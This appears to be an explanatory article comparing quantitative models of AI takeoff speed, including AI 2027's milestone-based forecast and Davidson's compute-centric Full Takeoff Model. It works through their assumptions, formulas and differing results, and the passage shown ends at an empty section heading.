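# AI 2027's takeoff model compared with other quantitative models of AI takeoff

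## What the takeoff models try to predict

In AI forecasting, takeoff is the period in which AI goes from automating much of AI research to far exceeding humans. Takeoff speed refers to how long that period lasts, while timelines concern when it begins. Whether forecasters expect takeoff to begin early or late, they may expect it to last ten months or ten years. Its length matters because it determines how long governments, companies and researchers have to adjust to AI somewhat better than humans before they face AI that is vastly better.

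In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than humans at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, so it could build one better than itself. He called the result an "intelligence explosion". In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom used "fast takeoff" to mean a transition from human-level AI to superintelligence within minutes, hours or days. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill consider a takeoff that short very unlikely, because computing power is limited and a new leading model takes about three months to train. Takeoff could still take anywhere from months to decades, and since 2023 several groups have tried to narrow that range with quantitative models.

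Nobody has observed a takeoff, so forecasters can't fit a model to one. They can observe AI research done by humans, including how many people work on it, how much computing power they use, and how quickly the computing needed for a given result falls. Most modellers fit a semi-endogenous growth model from economics, in which research drives progress but ideas get harder to find, to this human era, and then let AI do the research. They assume that the relation between effort and progress stays the same after the switch. Davidson and Houlden (2025) acknowledge this in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*. They leave out the possibilities that superhuman AI finds a radically new paradigm and that the current one stops yielding progress soon after automation, so they say they underestimate both extremes.

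### Compute, software and their product

AI improves because developers use more computing power, or compute, and because they find software that gets more out of it. Davidson and Houlden count every source of progress other than additional compute as software, including algorithms, training data, fine-tuning and the techniques that let a model reason for longer before it answers.

Software efficiency is how much capability algorithms and data extract from a given amount of computing. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, fixes the unit by a test of indifference: software efficiency has doubled when a developer would as soon have the new software as twice the compute. With that unit the two sources of progress multiply into one quantity:

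effective compute = software efficiency × physical compute

Researchers count physical compute in FLOP, or floating-point operations, which are single arithmetic steps. In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, Davidson (2023) gives the example that one FLOP with 2025 software might achieve as much as ten with 2020 software. A factor of ten is an order of magnitude, or OOM, and researchers usually measure differences in compute in OOMs. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill estimate that training compute has recently grown about 4.2 times a year and that algorithms have improved about 3 times a year, which together give roughly one OOM of effective compute a year. They estimate a gap of about three OOMs between GPT-2 and GPT-3, and another three between GPT-3 and GPT-4.

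When forecasters express both the distance and the speed in OOMs, they can make a first estimate of how long takeoff will last by dividing the distance by the speed. Davidson guessed in 2023 that AI able to perform all cognitive tasks would need four OOMs more effective compute than AI able to perform a fifth of them. If human effort alone adds half an OOM a year, takeoff lasts eight years. The more elaborate parts of the models all deal with how the speed changes during takeoff.

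In *GATE*, a paper on Epoch AI's model of AI and economic growth, Erdil, Potlogea, Besiroglu and colleagues (2025) point out that the single scale treats an algorithm that makes existing abilities cheaper as equivalent to one that makes new abilities possible. Key thresholds could therefore arrive earlier or later than such a model indicates. *GATE* uses the scale anyway because too little is known about how the two kinds of improvement relate to model them separately.

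### The feedback loop and the returns to research

As long as humans do the research, the workforce grows only as fast as companies can hire. Once AI does it, better software lets the same chips run more and better AI researchers, who then improve the software further, and the cycle repeats.

Similar loops exist in hardware, where AI could design better chips and, with robots, build more chip factories, but these loops are slower. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill estimate that the software loop has a lag of a few months, the time it takes to train a new model, and less for improvements made after training. Factories need many months to produce enough chips of a better design to matter, and a new factory takes years to build. Much of the debate is therefore about a software intelligence explosion, in which AI progress accelerates because AI improves its own software, without more hardware.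 *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), the research supplement behind the scenario *AI 2027*, concentrates on the software loop for the same reason.

A feedback loop does not by itself produce acceleration, because the next improvement gets harder to find as the workforce grows. Whether progress accelerates depends on the returns to software research, written r, which is the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. The definition uses cumulative effort because doubling the staff overnight does not double the technology. In Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, 200 people working for a year count as twice the input of 100 people working for a year.

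Suppose a company has put 100 units of effort into its software, and its AI researchers now add 100 units a year using a fixed stock of chips. For simplicity, assume these researchers improve only at the end of each doubling of total effort. After one year, total effort has doubled to 200 units, and the next doubling requires another 200. How long that takes depends on how much the software, and therefore the AI researchers, have improved.

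| r | Software after the first doubling of effort | Effort then supplied per year | Time for the second doubling | Time for the third doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.4 times as good | 141 units | 17 months | 24 months |
| 1 | 2 times as good | 200 units | 12 months | 12 months |
| 2 | 4 times as good | 400 units | 6 months | 3 months |

If the value is above 1, each doubling comes sooner than the last, even though it requires twice as much work. If it is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last. If it is exactly 1, growth is exponential at a steady rate.

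Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill give human population as a historical example of r above 1. The population took about 1,100 years to double from 200 million at the start of the common era, but only 40 years to double from 3.2 billion in 1960. More people meant more farmers and more people thinking of better ways to farm. Such acceleration can't last forever, because r falls below 1 as a technology nears its physical limits, and the growth curve then flattens into an S shape.

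The value of r alone does not determine how much software improves during a takeoff. When AI takes over the research, progress speeds up at once, whatever r is. If that initial speed-up is large, software can still improve a great deal before progress slows, even with r somewhat below 1. A takeoff with r above 1 can also end early if little improvement remains to be found. Davidson and Houlden's results therefore depend mainly on the initial speed-up, r, and the distance to the limits of software. Published estimates of r for AI software fall on both sides of 1, so the data do not settle whether progress would accelerate or slow after the initial speed-up.

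### Five models

Davidson built the Full Takeoff Model (FTM), the oldest of the five models, at the philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). It tracks software research, chip research and spending as AI takes over a growing share of tasks. The Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model (GATE) includes similar dynamics in a model of the world economy, in which a hypothetical planner decides each year how much to consume and how much to invest in AI. Epoch AI's announcement of *GATE* (2025) reports the model's results mostly as growth rates and investment shares.

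*AI 2027* appeared about two weeks after GATE and works differently. Kokotajlo and Lifland's model starts at the superhuman coder (SC), an AI that can do the coding in AI research as well as the best human coder, but 30 times faster and in many copies. The model ends at artificial superintelligence (ASI), an AI much better than the best human at virtually every cognitive task. For each step in between, they estimate how long humans alone would take, then divide by how much AI speeds up the work.

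Davidson and Houlden, of the research organisation Forethought, start from what they call ASARA, AI that fully automates AI research. Their calculation assumes 30 copies of each human researcher, each working at 30 times human speed. The most recent model is the *AI Futures Model* (2025), which the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, made to replace its earlier work. It measures takeoff from the automated coder (AC), AI that can replace a company's whole coding staff, which is a weaker requirement than the superhuman coder.

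| Model | Authors and date | What is simulated | Start point | End point | Headline result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full Takeoff Model | Davidson, June 2023 | Software and chip research, spending and world output under growing automation | AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks | AI could readily automate 100% | Median of about 3 years |
| GATE | Epoch AI, March 2025 | Investment, automation and growth in the world economy | The economy of 2025 | No takeoff end point; full automation is the main landmark | Growth at 2 to 20 times the usual 3% a year during automation |
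| *AI 2027* takeoff forecast | Kokotajlo and Lifland, April 2025 | Software research with no increase in training compute | SC, assumed for March 2027 | ASI | Median of about 1 year |
| Software intelligence explosion model | Davidson and Houlden, August 2025 | Software progress on constant compute after full automation | ASARA in use | None; the result is progress within a set time | About 60% chance of more than 3 years of progress in under 1 year |
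| AI Futures Model | AI Futures Project, December 2025 | Automation of coding and of research judgement, with growing compute | AC | ASI | 26% chance of under 1 year, 43% of under 3 years, with Lifland's parameters |

### Why the durations do not line up

Davidson's three years and the one year of *AI 2027* are largely estimates for different events. Davidson's interval starts when AI could take over a fifth of cognitive work across the economy and ends when AI matches human professionals at all of it. The interval in *AI 2027* starts once coding is automated and continues well past human level. Davidson's headline figure leaves out the time from human-level AI to superintelligence, for which his best guess in 2023 was less than a year. He was therefore much closer to *AI 2027* on the later part of takeoff than the table suggests.

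Davidson admits that his choice of 20% is fairly arbitrary. At 5%, a few isolated successes such as automated driving could trigger the start, and at 50% AI might already be transforming the economy. His results also depend on which tasks he counts. Across the same simulations, the median is 2.9 years for tasks in the general economy and 4.3 years for tasks in software and hardware research alone. Both figures concern what AI could readily do, and Davidson expects that actual deployment would generally lag behind.

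The other models' starting points differ less, but enough to affect comparisons. The AI Futures Model starts from an automated coder, which is easier to build than a superhuman coder and so comes earlier. Its odds therefore cannot be compared directly with the one-year median of *AI 2027*. When the AI Futures Project compares its two models, it measures both from the superhuman coder. The models also treat hardware differently. Kokotajlo and Lifland allow no growth in training compute, and Davidson and Houlden hold all compute constant, whereas the other three models let compute grow. Any growth in compute would add to the progress that the fixed-compute models predict.

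Davidson and Houlden's result is an amount of AI progress, not a duration. Their unit is a year of progress at the recent pace, from compute and software together. They assume that software accounted for half of that pace, so "three years of progress in one year" means six years' worth of software progress in one year.

Davidson and Houlden attempt to convert *AI 2027*'s forecast into years of progress at the recent pace. *AI 2027* has a median of eight months from the superhuman coder, which they treat as roughly equal to ASARA, to the superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR). The SIAR's lead over the best human researcher is twice the best researcher's lead over the median one. They assume that the median researcher at a leading company ranks about 1,000th in the world, which puts the best researcher a thousandfold ahead in rank. Doubling that lead on a logarithmic scale puts the SIAR a millionfold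 ahead of the best human. ASARA is a hundredfold behind the best human, so the full climb from ASARA to the SIAR is a hundred millionfold. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt has guessed that a climb of that size takes six OOMs of effective compute, or about six years at the recent pace. Getting from the SIAR to ASI takes another five months in *AI 2027* and covers perhaps four more years of progress, for a total of ten years of progress in thirteen months. Davidson and Houlden's model gives a probability of about 20% to a takeoff faster than that.

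Every step in this reasoning is a guess, as they say, and the superhuman coder is only loosely equivalent to ASARA. This is still a better comparison than one between the headline numbers, and it places the *AI 2027* median within their range, towards the fast end.

The models also differ in whether their makers trust them for the period after AI research is fully automated, which is the period *AI 2027* is about. The AI Futures Project notes that Davidson's Full Takeoff Model and GATE, by Erdil and colleagues, both produce figures for this period, but that their makers don't claim to model it well. Davidson writes that he mostly focuses on the run-up to human-level AI because he thinks a fast takeoff is most likely to start there. Erdil and colleagues list growth after full automation among the predictions that need refining, because GATE leaves out AI's effect on research in other fields.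 Epoch AI adds that GATE's outputs are conditional on its assumptions and are not Epoch's own forecasts.

The other three models are meant to predict this period, though with little confidence in the exact figures. Davidson and Houlden call their model a "back-of-the-envelope calculation". In December 2025 Kokotajlo and Lifland added a disclaimer that their forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgement, since there is too little evidence to extrapolate conclusively. Kokotajlo writes that he thinks the AI Futures Model is the best available model of automated AI research, but that he trusts it less on takeoff speeds than on timelines.

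## How AI 2027 turns capability milestones into dates

Kokotajlo and Lifland divide takeoff into three gaps between four milestones. For each gap, they estimate how many years human researchers would need to cross it without AI help or more compute. They then divide this human-only time by the progress multiplier, which is how many times faster AI software improves with AI help than with human researchers alone. If humans would need four years and the multiplier is five, crossing the gap takes just under ten months. In the actual calculation, the multiplier rises as AI improves during the gap, so crossing it takes even less time.

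Improvements get harder to find, so an AI that doubles the pace of research today would not keep it at double today's pace forever. In a 2026 podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland explained that he could still divide one estimate by the other because both refer to the same stretch of research, and humans doing that research without AI would face the same diminishing returns.

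### The four milestones

The calculation starts from March 2027, when the superhuman coder (SC) arrives in the scenario. *Timelines Forecast*, a separate supplement by Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), estimates when such a system will actually arrive.

Besides the thirtyfold speed, Kokotajlo and Lifland require that a company could use 5% of its compute to run 30 times as many superhuman coders as it has human researchers. The AI has to implement experiments but doesn't have to think them up or decide which ones to run, a skill that AI researchers call research taste.

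A superhuman AI researcher (SAR) runs at the same speed and in the same numbers but does the best researcher's whole job, including the parts that need research taste. The next milestone is the superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR), whose lead over the best researcher is twice the best researcher's lead over the median one on a logarithmic scale. If a company's best researcher is worth five median ones, an SIAR is worth 25 of the best. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) requires a similar lead at every cognitive task, measured against a whole profession instead of one company's staff.

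### How long humans would need

To estimate the first gap, Kokotajlo and Lifland ask how long a company's researchers would need to build an SAR if the company had a superhuman coder but couldn't use it for research. The company keeps the same human staff and chips, and it can't train anything with more compute than it used to train the superhuman coder. The answer depends on what the superhuman coder still lacks, so they give each possibility a probability.

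| What separates SC from SAR | Probability | Human-only time (80% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, or almost nothing | 15% | 0 years |
| Skills that need new training environments, at no extra compute cost | 25% | 2 years (1 to 4) |
| Skills that would take much more compute to train, unless algorithms improve first | 30% | About 5 years (2 to 15) |
| A scientific problem, such as learning from too little data | 30% | About 5 years (2 to 15) |

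The first row reflects how badly people have predicted which skills will be hard for machines. In the second and third rows, engineers would build environments that teach research, for example by having an AI predict an experiment's result before the experiment is run. The fourth covers cases where new environments aren't enough, perhaps because judging whether research is good is much harder than checking whether code works. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that such a problem would take years but not decades to solve, since game-playing AI overcame many similar barriers in about a decade. They combine the last three rows into one distribution with a median of 4 years and an 80% interval of 1.5 to 10 years, and keep the 15% chance of zero years.

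For the later gaps, AI 2027 extrapolates from the improvement from an AI equal to the company's median researcher to an SAR, rather than breaking each gap down this way. The extrapolation uses a rule for diminishing returns, under which each equal step up in research ability requires total research effort to grow by the same factor.

They assume that reaching the automated median researcher takes 10 years of effort in total, measured at the 2025 pace. Getting from there to an SAR takes humans another 5 years, so total effort grows from 10 to 15, a factor of 1.5. By definition the climb from SAR to SIAR is twice as long, so effort has to grow by 1.5 twice more, from 15 to 22.5 and then to about 34. In the form that Kokotajlo and Lifland use:

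15 × 2^(2 × log2(1.5)) − 15 ≈ 19 years

The term log2(1.5), about 0.58, is the number of doublings of effort in the first climb. The factor of 2 in front of it makes the second climb twice as long as the first.

The result depends heavily on the 5-year estimate, for which AI 2027 gives an 80% interval of 1 to 25 years. If the first climb takes 1 year, the formula gives 2.3 years for the next gap. If it takes 10 years, the next gap is 60, and if it takes 25, almost 400. The simulation produces a median of 19 years for this gap, with an 80% interval of 2.3 to 380.

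AI 2027 measures the last gap, from SIAR to ASI, in multiples of the gap from SAR to SIAR. It guesses that matching the lead across a whole profession takes a bit less than one such multiple, and that extending it to all cognitive tasks takes about half of one. The total is 1.25, which it raises to 1.5, citing an expected increase in r, the returns to research. But an increase would shorten the gap, and elsewhere AI 2027 expects r to fall, so the explanation probably should have said "decrease".

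With every input at its median, the same formula gives about 80 years for this gap. The simulation's median is 95 years, with an 80% interval of 2.4 to 1,000,000 years. The upper end is so high because the formula compounds one uncertain number with another. If the last gap is 7.5 climbs long, the top of Kokotajlo and Lifland's interval, humans take about 15,000 years to cross it even with every other input at its median. Kokotajlo and Lifland think a million years is probably too high, but they can imagine software progress slowing drastically before ASI if training compute never grows.

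### How much AI would speed up the work

In Kokotajlo and Lifland's definition, a multiplier of 5 means that a company makes as much algorithmic progress in one week with AI help as it would in five weeks without it. They give the superhuman coder a multiplier of 5. They think it would speed up coding itself about a hundredfold, but researchers would still have to wait for experiments to run, interpret the results and decide what to try next.

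Kokotajlo and Lifland expect most of the gain to come from using chips better. Today a company spreads its chips over many projects, partly because each team leaves them idle while it writes code. A team with a fifth of the company's chips might go only 1.5 times faster if it had all of them. With all the chips and near-instant coding, it could start each experiment soon after the last one finished, and might go 5 times faster. They estimate that concentrating chips on the best project would speed up research 1.5 to 3 times overall. Running smaller experiments adds a factor of 1.2 to 2, as does avoiding wasted runs, and more elaborate experiments add 1.1 to 1.5. They also allow for a loss of up to a fifth, because copies of one AI share the same blind spots. Multiplying these estimates gives 5.8, which they lower to 5.

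When Kokotajlo and Lifland extended this method to the SAR, they got 417 and rejected it because it felt too high. Two other methods gave them 26 and 24. The first starts from a sevenfold gain for researchers working 30 times faster on a fixed supply of chips, a figure based on informal surveys about compute. It then adjusts for more workers (3 times), better workers (2.5 times) and lost diversity. The second starts from estimates by five current or former employees of leading AI companies of how much faster overall AI progress would go with 30 copies of each colleague working at 30 times the speed. The estimates ranged from 1.5 to 20 times and averaged about 5. Kokotajlo and Lifland doubled that average because only about half of recent progress came from software, then multiplied by 2.5 because an SAR matches the best researcher instead of the average one.

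Kokotajlo and Lifland settled on 25 and found the agreement between the two methods surprising. The methods aren't fully independent, since both use the same factor of 2.5 for better workers. That factor is based on the answers of eight friends who work or have worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Their median answer was that a company staffed entirely by people as good as its best researcher would progress 6.25 times faster than one staffed by median researchers. Kokotajlo and Lifland took the square root, 2.5, because they reasoned that a real company is already about halfway between the two.

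The same small survey supports the multiplier for the SIAR. Respondents put the gap between the median and best researchers at 3.25 times, counting research taste alone. An SIAR is two such gaps above an SAR, so the multiplier grows by a factor of 3.25², or roughly 10, to 250. ASI is another 1.25 steps of that size above an SIAR, which would multiply the figure by about 18. Kokotajlo and Lifland use 8 instead because they expect diminishing returns, which gives a multiplier of 2,000.

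### From human years to calendar time

The simulation raises the multiplier exponentially across each gap. Halfway from SC to SAR, for example, it is about 11, the geometric mean of 5 and 25. If a gap takes H human-only years and the multiplier rises from m1 to m2 along the way, then adding up the time for each small piece of work gives

calendar time = (H / m1) × (1 − m1/m2) / ln(m2/m1)

where ln is the natural logarithm. For the first gap, H/m1 is 4/5, or 0.8 years, which is how long the work would take if the multiplier stayed at 5. The second factor is 1 − 5/25, also 0.8, and ln(5) is 1.61. The result is 0.40 years, so the improvement during the gap halves the time. More than two thirds of those five months go on the first half of the work, while the AI is still relatively slow.

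| Gap | Human-only time, median (80% interval) | Multiplier, start to end | Calendar time by the formula | Simulated median (80% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SC to SAR | 15% chance of 0 years; otherwise 4 (1.5 to 10) | 5 to 25 | 0.40 years | 0.3 years (0 to 0.95) |
| SAR to SIAR | 19 years (2.3 to 380) | 25 to 250 | 0.30 years | 0.3 years (0.04 to 56) |
| SIAR to ASI | 95 years (2.4 to 1,000,000) | 250 to 2,000 | 0.16 years | 0.16 years (0.01 to over 100) |

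The simulated median for the first gap is lower than 0.40 years because of the 15% chance that the gap doesn't exist. This chance lowers the median human-only time from 4 years to about 3.3, and the calendar time to about four months.

The 56-year figure in the second row looks like a mistake. The formula converts 380 human-only years to about 6 calendar years at these multipliers. Kokotajlo and Lifland also give 2034 as the late end of their 80% interval for the SIAR's arrival, which would be impossible if this gap alone had a one-in-ten chance of lasting more than 56 years.

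AI 2027 estimates that the last stage of takeoff would take human researchers 95 years, longer than any other stage. It is nevertheless the shortest stage on the calendar, at two months, because the forecast assumes that AI will do the research 250 to 2,000 times faster than humans. The two-month figure therefore depends on speed multipliers that nobody can observe yet.

| Milestone | Simulated median date (80% interval) | Date in the scenario |
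|---|---|---|
| SC | March 2027 (assumed) | March 2027 |
| SAR | July 2027 (March 2027 to March 2028) | August 2027 |
| SIAR | November 2027 (May 2027 to 2034) | November 2027 |
| ASI | April 2028 (June 2027 to after 2100) | December 2027 |

The three median gaps add up to about nine months, but the median date for ASI is thirteen months after the start. It is later because each gap has a small chance of lasting very long, and a single long gap makes the whole takeoff slow. In at least a tenth of the simulations, ASI doesn't arrive this century.

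In the ending where the companies keep racing, the scenario reaches ASI four months before the simulated median. Kokotajlo and Lifland set the story's dates before they finished adjusting the forecast, and they consider those dates nearly as plausible as their medians. Lifland told AXRP that the takeoff forecast helped the team place the milestones relative to one another, but otherwise served mainly to explain their reasoning. Changing the speed of takeoff in the story would have required a lot of rewriting.

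### The returns to research that these numbers imply

Kokotajlo and Lifland also calculate the value of r that their estimates imply for the step from the automated median researcher to the SAR. Total effort grows from 10 to 15 years, or 0.58 doublings. They assume the multiplier rises about fivefold over the same step, or 2.3 doublings. Dividing 2.3 by 0.58 gives an r of about 4. If the step takes humans 10 years instead of 5, effort doubles once and r is 2.3.

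An r of 4 is high compared with Davidson's 2022 best guess of 2, and Kokotajlo and Lifland say their figure is at the high end of his calculations. They count doublings of the progress multiplier, whereas Davidson mainly measures how much less compute a given result requires. The two sides disagree about which measure is right.

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project said the same model used r values of 2.77 and 1.56 at different points, and called the original estimate of r crude. These two lower values appear to come from the published medians. Between SAR and SIAR the multiplier rises tenfold, or 3.3 doublings, while total effort grows from 15 to 34 years, or 1.2 doublings, which makes r about 2.8. Between SIAR and ASI the multiplier rises eightfold, or 3 doublings, while effort grows from 34 to 129 years, or 1.9 doublings, which makes r 1.56.

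The three values therefore seem to describe successive stages of one takeoff in which returns fall. If r had stayed at 4 after the SAR, two more climbs would have raised the multiplier 25-fold, to 625. Kokotajlo and Lifland chose 250 because they counted only research taste from that point on. Even the lowest value is well above 1, so progress keeps accelerating. The AI Futures Project calculates that each doubling of the multiplier takes 64% as long as the previous one when r is 2.77, and 78% as long when r is 1.56.

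### What the simulation leaves out

Kokotajlo and Lifland did not have time to model growth in compute or uncertainty in the multipliers. Compute growth would matter most in the simulations where software progress stalls, and uncertainty in the multipliers would widen the intervals. All of the spread in the published dates comes from human-only time, because the multipliers are fixed. Every simulation uses a multiplier of 25 for the SAR, although one of the two methods used to estimate it gives a 90% interval of 8 to 139.

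All the inputs rest partly on intuition, as Kokotajlo and Lifland acknowledge, but the human-only times have the least evidence. Lifland told AXRP that these times are probably the method's biggest weakness, because it is hard to know how to ask anyone about them. Researchers can compare their best colleague with a typical one, but they have no experience of spending decades improving an AI that already outperforms every human researcher. Kokotajlo supplied some of the estimates, and Lifland extrapolated from them to later milestones. They didn't have time to estimate each number independently, and they say the result is closer to Kokotajlo's view than to Lifland's.

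### FutureSearch's slower forecasts

Kokotajlo and Lifland also asked four professional forecasters from FutureSearch, a forecasting company, to estimate the first two gaps. Their combined median for SC to SAR was 0.55 years, with an 80% interval of 0 to 2.1. That median puts the SAR in October 2027 instead of July. Three of them also forecast the second gap, assuming an SAR arrives in 2027. Their median was 1 year, with an interval of 0.1 to 2.1, compared with Kokotajlo and Lifland's 0.3 years.

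The FutureSearch forecasters expected the second gap to take longer to cross than Kokotajlo and Lifland did, even though their median for human-only time was shorter, at 11.5 years instead of 19. At the multipliers that Kokotajlo and Lifland use, 11.5 human-only years would take about two months. The FutureSearch forecasters predicted a year, which implies an average speed-up of only about 12, compared with more than 60 in the original forecast. They may not have derived one number from the other, but together their answers suggest much more doubt about how much AI would speed up research. They also saw less risk of a very long delay, with the top of their interval for human-only time at 27 years instead of 380.

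FutureSearch's separate forecast for the arrival of the superhuman coder was also later, with a median of 2033, compared with 2030 for Lifland and 2028 for Jurkovic. Schwarz, in *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027 Not So Fast*, traces the largest disagreement to software work without ready-made tests or other outside feedback. FutureSearch expected AI to need about 18 months to master this work, 14 months more than the other forecasters expected. A year later, FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) moved its author's own forecast for the superhuman coder from 2032 to 2031, after he saw several of the scenario's predictions begin to come true.

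## The 2023 compute-centric model and why AI 2027 is faster

Two years before *AI 2027*, Davidson built the Full Takeoff Model (FTM) around a different quantity, the effective compute in the world's largest AI training run. In the FTM, AI can do more tasks as effective compute grows, and AI's work on those tasks makes effective compute grow faster. Davidson defines takeoff as the time between AI that could automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could automate all of them.

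### The gap between partial and full automation

Davidson started from Ajeya Cotra's 2020 biological anchors report, which estimated the compute needed to train transformative AI by comparing machines with brains. In his full *Takeoff speeds report*, he raised Cotra's median by one OOM and assumed that AI able to do every cognitive task would take 10^36 FLOP to train with 2020 algorithms. The largest known training run in mid-2022 used about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, more than 11 OOMs less.

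Davidson then added a lower requirement of 10^32 FLOP for AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks. The two requirements are 4 OOMs apart, which is the effective-compute gap that AI has to cross during takeoff. He weights each task by what people earned from it in 2020, and he includes the thinking in manual jobs, such as a plumber's choice of how to fix a problem. AI counts as able to do a task if employers could profitably adapt their work to use AI for it within a year. For AI to automate the task, there must also be enough compute to replace everyone who does it.

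Nobody can measure this gap, so Davidson estimated it from analogies, which give very different sizes. He guessed that AI able to do a fifth of language tasks would need two more improvements as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-3 before it could do them all, which suggests about 5 OOMs. A comparison with human brains suggests a smaller gap. From studies of brain size, he estimated that a 10% larger brain adds about 4.5 IQ points. A tenfold increase is about 24 such steps, or roughly 110 points, enough to go from an IQ of 45 to 155. If training compute rises with the square of a model's size, a model ten times larger needs 2 OOMs more compute.

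The brain comparison probably makes the gap look too small, because AI's abilities are much more uneven than a person's. The *Takeoff speeds report* points out that someone with an IQ of 45 can't multiply seven-digit numbers, but a calculator can. AI could take over some work long before it can do the rest. The gap could still be small, though, because automating part of a job is often awkward. An AI that writes presentations from a carefully formatted plan saves little time if someone has to prepare the plan, so employers might automate very little until AI can do almost everything. Davidson settled on 4 OOMs and considered anything from 1 to 8 plausible.

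If the requirement for full automation stays fixed, a wider gap between it and the lower threshold makes takeoff slower but brings full automation sooner. This is because AI reaches the lower threshold earlier and has more time to speed up its own development.

### How automation feeds back into progress

The FTM splits the effective compute of the largest training run into three factors:

effective compute = software × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent

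The growth rates of the three factors add up to the growth rate of effective compute. Spending follows assumptions about how fast investors and chip factories can expand. Software and hardware both follow the semi-endogenous rule:

growth of software or hardware efficiency = r × growth of cumulative research effort

For hardware, Davidson estimated an r of 5.2 from the price and performance of graphics chips between 2006 and 2022. His data for software were much weaker. The compute needed to reach a fixed score in image recognition had halved every 16 months, so efficiency grew by about 52% a year, continuously compounded. Research spending in the field had grown by about 20% a year, which gives an r of about 2.5. He halved this to 1.25 because researchers get quick feedback on an established benchmark and would have less to guide them towards a kind of AI that nobody has built. In the simulations,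 he varied it from 0.8 to 5.

Epoch AI's *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* uses three production functions to model how AI contributes to goods and services, hardware research, and software research. Each combines capital, human labour and the effective compute that runs AI workers. The share of tasks AI can do determines how much of the labour it can replace. The outputs of these functions then set the capital, compute and automation available in the next time step.

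Leaving out capital, the work done when AI performs a share x of the tasks is

work = [x × (AI work per task)^ρ + (1 − x) × (human work per task)^ρ]^(1/ρ)

The parameter ρ sets how far the tasks that AI can't do hold back the rest. Davidson's guess is −0.5, which corresponds to an elasticity of substitution of about two thirds. When AI automates a fraction x of tasks, people move to the remaining ones. If AI matches their output per task, total output rises by a factor of 1/(1 − x). If AI does far more than that, the remaining human tasks become the bottleneck, and total output rises by a factor of at most 1/(1 − x)^3. Automating half the tasks therefore multiplies output by between 2 and 8, and automating three quarters multiplies it by between 4 and 64.

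The full model also reserves some tasks for machinery, or for experiment compute in software research, so even unlimited AI labour would produce only limited gains. Davidson's "wild guess" is that, without more capital, unlimited AI labour would speed up hardware research about a hundredfold and raise world output about sixfold.

One turn of the loop might start when AI can do half of all research tasks. The table below uses Davidson's growth rates for human effort and the smallest possible boost from AI, a doubling of research work. It assumes the remaining tasks are spread evenly across the gap, so each tenfold increase in effective compute automates another 20% of tasks.

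| | Without AI help in research | With AI doing half the research tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of cumulative software effort | 25% a year | 50% a year |
| Growth of software efficiency (1.25 times as fast) | 31% | 63% |
| Growth of FLOP per dollar | 23% | 46% |
| Growth of spending on the largest run | 22% | 22% |
| Growth of effective compute | 76% | 131% |
| The same growth in OOMs | 0.33 a year | 0.57 a year |
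| Share of tasks AI can do after one year | 57% | 61% |

The percentages are continuously compounded rates, so they can be added. If these rates hold for a year, AI's share of tasks rises from 50% to 61%. The minimum boost to research then rises from 2 to about 2.6, and the next turn starts faster. Diminishing returns work against this speedup, since the stock of past research also grows faster and each year's work adds proportionally less to it. In the full model, AI also raises world output, which pays for more chips.

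### Three years of takeoff and a date around 2040

In Davidson's simplest calculation, which ignores automation, crossing the 4-OOM gap takes eight years. The full model adds delays that lengthen this to about twelve, and AI automation then shortens it to about five.

The median of three years comes from 10,000 runs of the calculation with randomly drawn inputs, presented in Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*. The typical gap in these runs is 3.3 OOMs instead of 4, because the gap cannot be wide when the requirement for full automation is low. In some runs, AI research is also easier to automate than the rest of the economy, so AI is already speeding up research considerably when takeoff begins. In the middle 80% of runs, takeoff lasts between 0.8 and 12.5 years.

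Davidson kept the three-year median as his own best guess but widened the range to 0.3 to 20 years. He gave more weight to very short takeoffs because AI might improve in a sudden jump, and to long ones because the FTM leaves out the time needed to gather data and deploy new systems.

He also took seriously the objection that AI needed decades to go from amateur to champion level in chess, Go and checkers, so it would be surprising if AI crossed the human range in most valuable work in under ten years. He replied that those projects had less investment and no help from AI, and that the range among people paid for their work is narrower than the range from beginner to champion. He still called the question very important for further research.

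Davidson's simulations produced a median date of 2043 for full automation, and the single run with his best-guess inputs produced 2044. Later accounts usually put the original forecast at 2040.

The FTM also links early arrival to fast takeoff. When Davidson lowered the typical requirement for full automation from about 10^36 to 10^31 FLOP, the median date moved to late 2033 and the median takeoff shrank from 2.9 to 1.7 years. If AI is easy to build, developers need a smaller increase in compute to reach full automation, and they can achieve much of that increase quickly by using a larger share of the world's chips for a single training run.

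### What happens with newer inputs

Compute and algorithms have improved faster than Davidson expected. The AI Futures Project reports in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) that the FTM with updated inputs gives medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

*Takeoff speeds update* revises the model with data up to the end of 2024 and makes two changes. The first replaces the original growth rate of effective compute, about 2.5 times a year, with Epoch AI's newer estimate of about 12 times a year. This change alone moves the predicted date of full automation from 2040 to late 2034.

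The second change assumes that the best AI systems of 2024, trained with about 10^27 effective FLOP, could already automate 2.5% of AI research tasks. In Davidson's model, going from 1% to 100% automation takes 6 orders of magnitude more effective FLOP, so full automation would need about 2 × 10^32 FLOP instead of 10^36. This change alone brings the date to 2032, and the two together bring it to late 2028.

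The growth rates come from measured trends, but the 2.5% is a judgement with little evidence behind it, and it lowers the requirement by almost four orders of magnitude. The update allows for this uncertainty, and for slower growth in spending, with scenarios that run from 2026 to 2035. In the central scenario, AI can automate about 20% of AI research tasks by the end of 2026 and all cognitive work by the end of 2028, so takeoff in Davidson's sense lasts roughly two years.

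### Davidson's estimate for the period after full automation

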